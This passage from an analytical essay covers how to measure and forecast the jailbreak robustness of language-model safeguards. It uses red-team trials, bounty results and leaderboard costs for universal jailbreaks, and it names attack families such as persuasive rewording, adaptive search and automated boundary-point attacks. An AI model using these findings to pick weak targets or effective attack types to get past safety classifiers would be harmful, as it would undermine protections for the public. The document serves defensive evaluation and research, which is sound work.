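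That interval is wide enough to support opposite conclusions. If people spent 100,000 hours a year attacking such a system, they might find anywhere from less than one universal jailbreak a year to about 150. The result also depends on what counts as a success. Anthropic called one of the other three jailbreaks borderline, and the remaining two worked on all eight questions but did not meet its definition of universal.

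| What counts as a success | Successes | Hours per success, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 660 to 146,000 |
| A universal or borderline one | 2 | 510 to 15,300 |
| Answers to all eight questions | 4 | 360 to 3,400 |

When testing produces no successful attacks, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate. If attacks succeed at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ T. For the prototype's 3,000 hours, that bound is one success per 1,000 hours. Showing a rate below one per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours of testing without a success, or about 150 years of full-time work.

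The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. If effort in the demo had been spread evenly over seven days and the success rate had been constant, the chance of four independent successes all falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have increased effort. But attackers also learn, so a person's fiftieth hour is probably more productive than their first.

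The demo's 3,700 hours were divided among 339 people, or about 11 hours each, so few of them came late in a long effort by one person. An attack that takes one skilled person 100 hours to develop could be feasible and still be unlikely to turn up. The interval therefore applies only to testers and methods like those in the trial, and adding more short attempts would not extend it to a long project.

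The demo was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas the operator of a live service can investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

### Later versions and other attackers

Further testing revealed attacks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers, since the second one judged answers without seeing the requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the whole exchange, then added a first check before it to save computing. In the final system, this check uses Claude's internal signals and passes about 5.5% of traffic on for closer screening. The system refuses 0.05% of ordinary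 traffic.

The team counted a flaw as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to get it to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
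| Whole-exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final system has the best rate, but a single flaw is weak evidence. If the system were no better than the original design, a split of the 14 flaws at least this favorable to it would still occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the bounty terms and questions changed between some trials. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, which by the rule of three is enough to rule out only rates above one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the prototype's only because the trial was shorter.

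The four universal jailbreaks of the original design took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own account. This is consistent with the demo's one success in 3,700 hours, because the average covers only people who succeeded and the demo's total includes everyone who failed. Published times to break a system often cover only successful attackers, which makes an attack look easier than it would be for a typical attacker.

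The results for the two-stage version depended heavily on who did the testing. Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A rate calculated from the bounty alone would not have predicted this.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for a few hundred dollars. The attack had taken months to develop, and the researchers used accounts exempt from bans. They expect that ordinary accounts would have been banned after repeated warnings. AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards, and both companies have since developed measures against the attack.

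The classifiers may have changed between the demo and AISI's test, so the two results don't establish a jump on an unchanged system. But a rate per hour of human effort could not have forecast the attack, because nobody in the demo was running anything like it and it depends more on computation and access than on hours of typing.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long AISI's own experts needed to break two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, they found a universal jailbreak for the first system in 10 minutes but needed more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. They could use a publicly known weakness against the first system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second.

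This is real progress for defenders. A success rate would not have shown it, because both jailbreaks worked about equally well once found. But two systems are too few to establish a trend. If the time needed to find a jailbreak kept rising 40-fold every six months, it would reach 280 hours and then more than 11,000, but nothing in the data supports either number. AISI's blog had announced no newer times of this kind by late October 2026.

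The gains are also uneven. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks.

AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into safeguards. Across the models in a public attack competition, a standard measure of capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This weak relationship complicates forecasts based on model capability, such as those of Panfilov and colleagues. Both results can be right, because Panfilov and colleagues used other models as attackers and measured the capability gap between attacker and target. But predicting time to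 break would require knowing how much effort a developer will put into safeguards, which is a business decision.

Testing time may also be shrinking. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Enough testers can still log many hours in a few days, but their results cannot include an attack that takes a month to develop.

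### A newer model that did worse

AI4I's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives success rates on recent Anthropic models across a much wider range of harms. The institute first attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It later added Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, and then rejudged all the results with one panel of five models from different companies. An attack counts as successful only if at least four of the five classify the answer as harmful.

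| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasive rewording, one try | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

Static disguises hardly worked, and Fable 5 resisted the other two attacks better than Opus 4.8 did. But Fable 5.1 lost all of that improvement, and a single persuasive rewording worked on it almost as often as a full search. A forecaster who extrapolated from the improvement between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would have wrongly predicted that Fable 5.1 would be more robust, even though no new attack was involved.

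Some of the decline may come from how the models were tested. AI4I attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model, which could have raised the success rate, and has not retested Fable 5 with that attacker. Fable 5 also gave no response to 44% of attempts in the two attacks used on all three models. Among attempts that got a response, adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, so most of Fable 5's advantage disappears. The gap remains for persuasion, which succeeded 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the time, respectively.

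The decline also varied by type of request. On child-safety requests, the success rate of adaptive search fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, which cannot be explained by a stronger attacker. On requests about economic and other crime, the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.5% to 15.7%.

By contrast, OpenAI reports improvements in its own September release, GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days after Fable 5.1, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also found that Astra responded more safely to difficult requests taken from real use and from earlier attacks by human testers. These results are encouraging for known attacks, but requests collected from earlier attacks are static and provide little evidence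 of what a person could do after studying Astra itself.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared companies' safeguards by the cost of breaking them. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose the other 500. The team ran the combinations through the companies' ordinary developer interfaces, so the tests included any filters the companies had in place. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

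| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

This fits AI4I's results for Fable 5, because an attacker who tailors a prompt to each request can succeed on 5% of them without finding one method that works on 75%. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record is more surprising, because it refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reports those refusals as part of its work on the model itself, so one plausible explanation is that the filters around the model stopped many of the requests it would have answered.

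Because FAR.AI drew its 1,000 combinations at random from a defined set, the rule of three is better justified here than in a trial with volunteers. Zero successes in 1,000 draws means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. The set contains more than 100 million combinations, so up to about 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The $14,200 is a lower limit on the cost of finding one by the same kind of random search.

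The 75% bar was also harder to reach than it sounds. In a human-labelled sample, FAR.AI's automatic judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates held for strong jailbreaks, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, though this is unlikely to change the ranking because the two pairs of models are so far apart.

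The more important limit is that the leaderboard excludes every attack that adapts to its target, because running such attacks across the whole test would have cost too much. Its developers note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. The results therefore show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist a broad suite of static attacks, but not how much a determined attacker would have to spend to break through their safeguards.

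### Whether cost is easier to forecast

The effort needed to break a system has clear advantages over attack success rate (ASR) as a measure of progress. ASR depends on the budget the tester chose, and once it reaches 100% it can't distinguish a system that breaks in ten minutes from one that takes seven hours. Effort is also closer to what a developer wants to know, which is who has the resources to break the system.

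The cost of breaking a model depends on how it is calculated, however. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok 4.5 on cybersecurity, which is the cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay to find just one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable, which was $206 with a quick first screening of each candidate and $954 without it. All three prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The models ranked in the same order under every method the team tried, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost.

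Cost also stops being a useful measure when a defense is strong. The same $14,200 limit applies wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including to Grok 4.5 on biology, so we can't use it to tell whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

A new method affects cost much as it affects ASR. If the known methods cost c₁, c₂, …, cₘ, the measured cost of breaking a system is the smallest of them, so adding a method can lower it but never raise it. Measured cost is therefore an upper limit on the best attacker's cost, just as suite ASR is a lower limit on that attacker's success rate. A curve of rising costs can be accurate for every known method and still be far too high once someone finds a cheaper one.

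The size of the drop depends on who pays for the invention. If a method costs F to develop and m each time someone uses it, and n breaks share the development cost, each break costs

F ÷ n + m

With an invented F of $100,000 and m of $300, the cost changes as follows.

| Breaks sharing the development cost | Cost of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $100,300 |
| 10 | $10,300 |
| 1,000 | $400 |

AISI's attack fits this pattern. It took months to develop, and runs then cost a few hundred dollars. For the first attacker, such a method may be no cheaper than hiring people to search by hand, but it becomes cheap when others can copy it. A developer can keep n small by blocking the attack quickly, and AISI withheld details and code for a similar reason. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack.

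Cost is therefore better to forecast than attack success rate (ASR) while attackers keep using the same methods, but it is no more reliable when they find new ones. A forecast should at least separate the cost of inventing an attack from the cost of repeating it, because the cost of repeating it may fall sharply in a day even if the cost of inventing one has been rising for years.

Attackers can also choose their target, so someone who wants help that several models can give only has to jailbreak the weakest one. In July 2026 that was Grok 4.5, for which a universal jailbreak cost about $58. Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on their own safeguards did not raise that price. In biology, however, FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

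## Forecasting methods that allow for attacks not yet invented

A new attack can invalidate a forecast of cost as quickly as a forecast of success rates. To allow for new attacks, a forecaster has to estimate how often effective ones appear and how much they raise the measured attack success rate (ASR). Several methods could help, though some come from other fields and make assumptions that attackers violate.

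### Leaving out a class of attack

To simulate a new attack class, a forecaster can remove every attack in a known class from the data, fit the forecast to the rest, and compare the forecast with the removed class's actual success rate. Repeating the test for each class gives a typical error, which is a rough guide to the error on the next new class.

Jailbreak Foundry's 30 attacks suit this test because Fang and colleagues ran them all on the same ten models and sorted them into five classes by how they present the harmful request. One class has three attacks that use structured formats such as computer code, and another has 11 that scramble or mask the request and rely on the model to recover it. The published averages are enough for a crude version of the test, in which the forecast for a class is the mean success rate of the attacks in the other four classes on the same model.

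| Model | Class left out | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Structured formats | 26% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | Scrambled requests | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Structured formats | 10% | 2% |

The forecast for structured formats was much too low for GPT-5.1 and too high for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company. A forecaster who knew the class's results on other models could have done better on GPT-5.1, because structured formats averaged 66% across all ten models. But no such average exists for a class that hasn't been invented, so a fair test has to remove the class being forecast from every model's data.

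A large error in this test does not always mean a large discontinuity. Another attack already succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, so adding structured formats could raise the attack success rate (ASR) of the whole suite by at most six points. GPT-OSS-120B shows the opposite risk, that one attack can succeed far more often than the others would suggest. Half of the 30 attacks never worked on it and 29 averaged less than 7%, but the other, Mousetrap, succeeded on 82% of requests.

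Researchers have also made forecasts for models left out of the data, which is an easier problem. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared new models' answers with those of models already tested. Using 50 of the 2,622 test prompts, they identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The set of attacks was the same for every model, so this result is no evidence about new attacks.

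The closest published tests that leave attacks out were done on detectors of malicious prompts. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a detector was 100% accurate on a random sample of held-back prompts, but its accuracy fell to 75.5% when the researchers kept three types of attack out of the training data. The random sample was too easy because 70% of its prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

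Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found a similar problem across 18 public datasets. The chance that a detector ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one was 0.996 under ordinary testing and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets in turn. The detectors had partly learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from, and standard remedies did not close the gap.

But detectors do not always do worse on attacks left out of training. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training. Attacks in all four families aimed to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions, so those left out may have closely resembled the others. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that a detector is less likely to catch a jailbreak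 the more the jailbreak's strategy differs from the rest.

The test therefore measures how different the known classes are from one another. It predicts the error on the next class only if that class is like a random draw from the same source. Under that assumption, the chance that a new class succeeds more often than all m known ones is

1 ÷ (m + 1)

With five known classes, the estimated chance is about 17%. The true chance is probably higher, because attackers look for new methods when the old ones stop working, and they have little reason to publish failures.

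### Splitting by date

Testing a forecast on an attack class left out of the fitting data lets the forecaster use later attacks to predict earlier ones, even if the later attacks built on the class left out. Splitting the data by date prevents this. The forecaster fits the forecast only to attacks published before a cutoff and tests it on those published afterwards, using the same language models throughout.

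Of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry, four date from 2023, eight from 2024 and 18 from 2025. A cutoff at the end of 2024 would leave 12 attacks for fitting and 18 for testing. On GPT-5.1, the older attacks would have given a suite ASR of at least 78%, so the 94% reached by a 2025 attack would not have been very surprising. On GPT-OSS-120B, Fang and colleagues single out two attacks as serious failures, Mousetrap and one that succeeded on 51% of requests, and both came after the cutoff.

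Even this test is not quite fair, because the models are newer than most of the attacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when 27 of the 30 attacks were already public, and could have trained it to resist them. Two attacks from 2023 never worked on it. Comparing old and new attacks on such a model partly measures how well the developer kept up with the literature. A fairer test would use models released before the cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old enough, but each of the 30 attacks succeeded on at least half of the requests, so there is little to forecast.

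The selection of attacks also matters. Fang and colleagues included only papers with results on two common benchmarks, and attackers may have started using a method long before its publication date.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used a date split to test a jailbreak detector. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023 and trained the detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. This slow decline in detection may be a best case. The dataset contains only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand for general use, so it leaves out computer-optimized attacks such as GCG, which appeared halfway through the period. The study also assumes that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

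A date split also relies on a single history of attacks. Tests at different cutoffs share much of the same data, so ten cutoffs provide much less evidence than ten independent tests. Most of that history predates the coding agents that now recombine published attacks, so the pace of invention may have changed.

### New classes as random arrivals

Instead of predicting what the next class will be, a forecaster can estimate how often one appears and how much it raises the ASR. The simplest model treats effective new classes as random arrivals at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of no arrival in t years is e^(−λt). If the ASR is A₀ before any arrival and A₁ after one, the expected ASR is

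e^(−λt) × A₀ + (1 − e^(−λt)) × A₁

Suppose that a fitted curve forecasts an ASR of 5%, that one effective new class arrives per year on average, and that the ASR would then be 60%. The chance of no arrival within a year is about 37%, so the expected ASR is

0.37 × 5% + 0.63 × 60% ≈ 40%

About 38 of those 40 points come from the second term, which a curve fitted to a fixed suite leaves out. Improving the fitted curve would barely help, because even if it correctly forecast 1% instead of 5%, the expected ASR would still be about 38%.

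The 40% is an average, and the actual attack success rate would be either 5% or 60%, so a forecaster should report both outcomes with their probabilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about the 63% chance of a serious failure than about the average.

This version ignores any second arrival. If each new class instead breaks a share q of the requests that are still unbroken, the expected ASR after t years is

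1 − (1 − A₀) × e^(−λqt)

If one class raises the ASR from 5% to 60%, q is about 0.58. The expected ASR is then 47% after one year and 70% after two. The jump could also vary between classes, in which case q is the average.

The arrival rate is hard to estimate. If a forecaster counts three effective new classes in three years, the usual 95% interval for the rate is about 0.2 to 2.9 per year. In the simpler model, that range gives an expected ASR after a year of anywhere from 15% to 57%.

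Counting papers gives more data, but the forecast then depends mostly on a judgment about which papers introduce new and effective attacks. Fang and colleagues cite a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024, or roughly 130 a year since the release of ChatGPT. If one paper in 100 introduced a class of attack that worked on the model in question, the expected attack success rate (ASR) after a year would be 45%. If one in 1,000 did, it would be 12%.

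The rate λ at which new attack classes appear may not be constant, since automation or a product change such as a larger context window could raise it. A forecaster can let λ vary with such changes, but then has to forecast the changes too.

### Counting what has turned up only once

Ecologists who sample insects in a forest face a related problem, because they want to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they have not seen. The Good–Turing estimate answers this from the sample alone:

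chance that the next observation is new ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. The formula works because an insect that is the only one of its species in the sample would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Such insects make up f₁ ÷ n of the sample.

Methods for estimating unseen species can be applied to attacks by treating each successful attempt as an observation and each kind of attack as a species. If testers record 500 successful attacks and ten kinds appear only once, the chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 2%.

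*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this approach to software testing. Programs called fuzzers search for bugs in other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Finding no bugs does not prove that there are none, but the estimate can put an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal one. In Böhme's tests on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as testing went on, even though the fuzzer used its earlier discoveries to choose new inputs.

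Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the residual risk for fuzzers that learn. A tester who trusted them might stop far too early and need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The estimators assume that each bug has a fixed chance of turning up, but a fuzzer that builds on promising inputs makes some bugs more likely to turn up over time.

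Attackers learn from earlier attempts, so random testing can underestimate the risk they pose. Suppose random testing would find a certain weakness once in ten million attempts. If 100,000 attempts miss it, the next random attempt probably will too. But a person who notices a partial success and works on it might find the weakness in a few hundred attempts, then use it every time.

Forecasts can correct for some learning. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues shuffle the results within short stretches of a fuzzer's run, during which its behavior changes little, so that they resemble random sampling. They then extrapolate the trend across those stretches. This cut the forecast error by at least a factor of ten on four of five programs. The correction relies on gradual change, but a new attack class can appear abruptly.

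*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI systems. Its method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops testing when it is low enough. The researchers tried the method on a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, where the failures fell into 538 categories. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%.

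The guarantee requires test sessions to be independent draws from the tasks users will bring. The chance of an unseen failure can then only fall as testing continues, because each discovery leaves one fewer failure unseen. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if that chance can change arbitrarily, since past sessions would give no information about the next one.

Their method can handle a difference between testing and real use if the developer knows how large it is. It weights each test by

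probability of the task in real use ÷ probability of the task in testing

This ratio must have a known upper limit. Testing almost never produces the inputs that belong to a new attack class, but an attacker may send only those inputs. The ratio is then enormous and unknown, so the weighting cannot correct for it. The method is better suited to accidental failures with ordinary users, or to attackers who choose at random from a known set.

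### Curves with breaks

A forecaster might instead hope for a more flexible curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly together. With a single break, their formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x ÷ d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The forecaster measures y, and x is what changes, such as model size. The constant a is the limit of y as x grows, b sets the overall level, and d is the position of the break. On logarithmic axes, the slope of y − a is −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. A small f makes the break sharp. Each further break adds another factor of the same form.

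The formula extrapolates well in many settings. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler ones on standard collections of scaling data, and it gave the best forecasts on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. They also report that it accurately forecast robustness to attacks. Unlike a plain power law, the formula can describe a curve that rises and then falls. The success rate of a cipher attack may follow such a curve as models become more capable.

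However, the data have to show signs of the break. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, the curve steepened at around 415 training examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only when their data included some results from models trained on at least 720 examples.

A hypothetical break with c₁ = 2 and f = 0.1 shows why. At half the break's position (x ÷ d = 0.5), the last factor in the formula is 0.9998, so the curve is within 0.02% of one with no break, a difference that ordinary measurement noise would hide. At twice the break's position, the factor is 0.25, so a forecast without the break would be four times too high. Many values of c₁ and d fit the early data equally well.

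A new attack class is even harder to locate than a break of this kind. A break lies at some point on the horizontal axis, which researchers can reach by training larger models or raising the budget. A new class changes the ASR of an unchanged model at the same budget, so measurements with the old attacks would not reveal it anywhere on the axis. A forecaster could plot ASR against calendar time, but the break would then fall on the date the new class was invented, which the formula cannot predict.

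*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolations from broken scaling laws as inherently uncertain and takes a Bayesian approach, which produces a range of possible curves. This range accounts for possible breaks better than a single curve does. But if the data contain no trace of a break, the range depends on the forecaster's assumptions about how common and how large breaks are, which the arrival model also requires.

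### Forecasting the most dangerous requests

Testing misses some failures because they are rare, even when the kind of attack is already known. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the most dangerous requests in a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst request in a much larger set would be.

Jones, Tong and their colleagues first estimate, for each request, the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. This estimate can be informative even if every answer in the test was safe, because a p of 0.1% is very different from zero. They convert each p to the score −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. Then they fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend the line to rarer scores.

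This means −ln p for the most dangerous request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, a forecaster measures the first two rows and calculates the others.

| Requests | −ln p | p for the most dangerous request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5% |

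The team tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts based on only ten points are sensitive to which requests are in the test. The largest set was also at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of requests.

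The method assumes that the test requests and later requests come from the same source. In the experiments, one language model wrote all the requests for a given substance from the same instruction. When the paper compared requests written by two models, the worst request became more dangerous at a different rate for each source, so each source needed its own line.

An attacker with a new method is a different source of requests. In the invented example, the forecast p for 100,000 requests is 2%. If the attacker finds a wording that works half the time, the forecast may still be right for requests from the old source, but it is useless for the attacker's. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt and left changes in the source of requests to later work. They also suggest applying the method to live traffic, where developers could update the forecast as users' requests change.

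### Responding faster

A developer who cannot predict new attacks can try to shorten the time they keep working. The arrival model shows how much this could help. If new classes arrive at a rate of λ per year and each one works for r years on average before the developer blocks it, the chance that at least one is working at a given moment is

1 − e^(−λr)

The next table uses the earlier example, in which one new attack class arrives per year and the ASR is 5% while every known class is blocked and 60% while a new one works.

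| Average time until blocked | Chance that a new class is working | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 40% |
| 11 weeks | 19% | 15% |
| 1 month | 8% | 9% |
| 1 week | 2% | 6% |

Eleven weeks is a realistic delay, since Adversa AI could still reproduce its attack on Grok 77 days after telling xAI about it. Cutting the delay to one week would lower the expected attack success rate by about nine points, even if the developer could not predict the next attack. However, the delay is measured from when attackers first use the new class, which may be long before the developer hears of it.

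*Rapid Response* (2024) tests a way to shorten the delay. A developer collects a few examples of a new jailbreak, automatically generates many similar ones, and uses them to train a model that screens requests. In the paper's benchmark, this substantially reduced the success rate of both the same jailbreaks and others that differed from the examples, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The generated examples were important for blocking attempts the developer had not seen. The paper leaves real-time detection of jailbreaks to further research, and without it the developer may have no examples to start from.

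Piet and colleagues tested frequent retraining on their timeline of real jailbreaks. Each week, they retrained a jailbreak detector on recent prompts, using its own judgments as the labels. With false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. It worked about as well as having people label all the data, because most new jailbreaks in 2023 were close enough to old ones for the detector to recognize and learn from.

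The detector cannot train itself on an attack it does not recognize at all. For these cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system that looks for the effects of a jailbreak. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, combines it with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, which was worse overall than the detector. But it was better at catching attacks unlike those in the training data, including GCG suffixes. A developer could use it to alert human analysts, who would supply examples for retraining.

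Fast response has limits that the average in the table does not show. An attacker who needs only one dangerous answer may get it on the first day. Someone who keeps a new method private and uses it sparingly may never give the developer an example to respond to. A developer also cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Safety cases with continued monitoring

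A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. Clymer and colleagues (2025) wrote one as an example for safeguards against misuse. In it, a hypothetical developer hires testers to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get round them. The developer then uses a model of potential misusers to estimate how many would give up and how much harm the rest could cause.

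Testing continues after the developer releases the system, and the developer updates the estimated risk when someone finds an easier attack. If the risk approaches an agreed limit, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The plan can therefore still work when a new attack class makes the original estimate wrong, provided that the developer learns of the new attacks and acts in time.

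One method forecasts how quickly the developer will react to a new attack, which is easier to test than a forecast of what attackers will invent. The developer can run drills in which outside experts use a new jailbreak, and measure how quickly it notices and blocks the attack. Drills are less informative about attacks that leave no obvious trace in the traffic.

The example from Clymer and colleagues shows how such an argument could work, but it is not evidence that any deployed system meets the standard. Its estimate of harm depends on how many people would attempt misuse and how easily they give up. There is little data on either. Continued testing also has to include people who invent new attacks, not just monthly reruns of the old suite.
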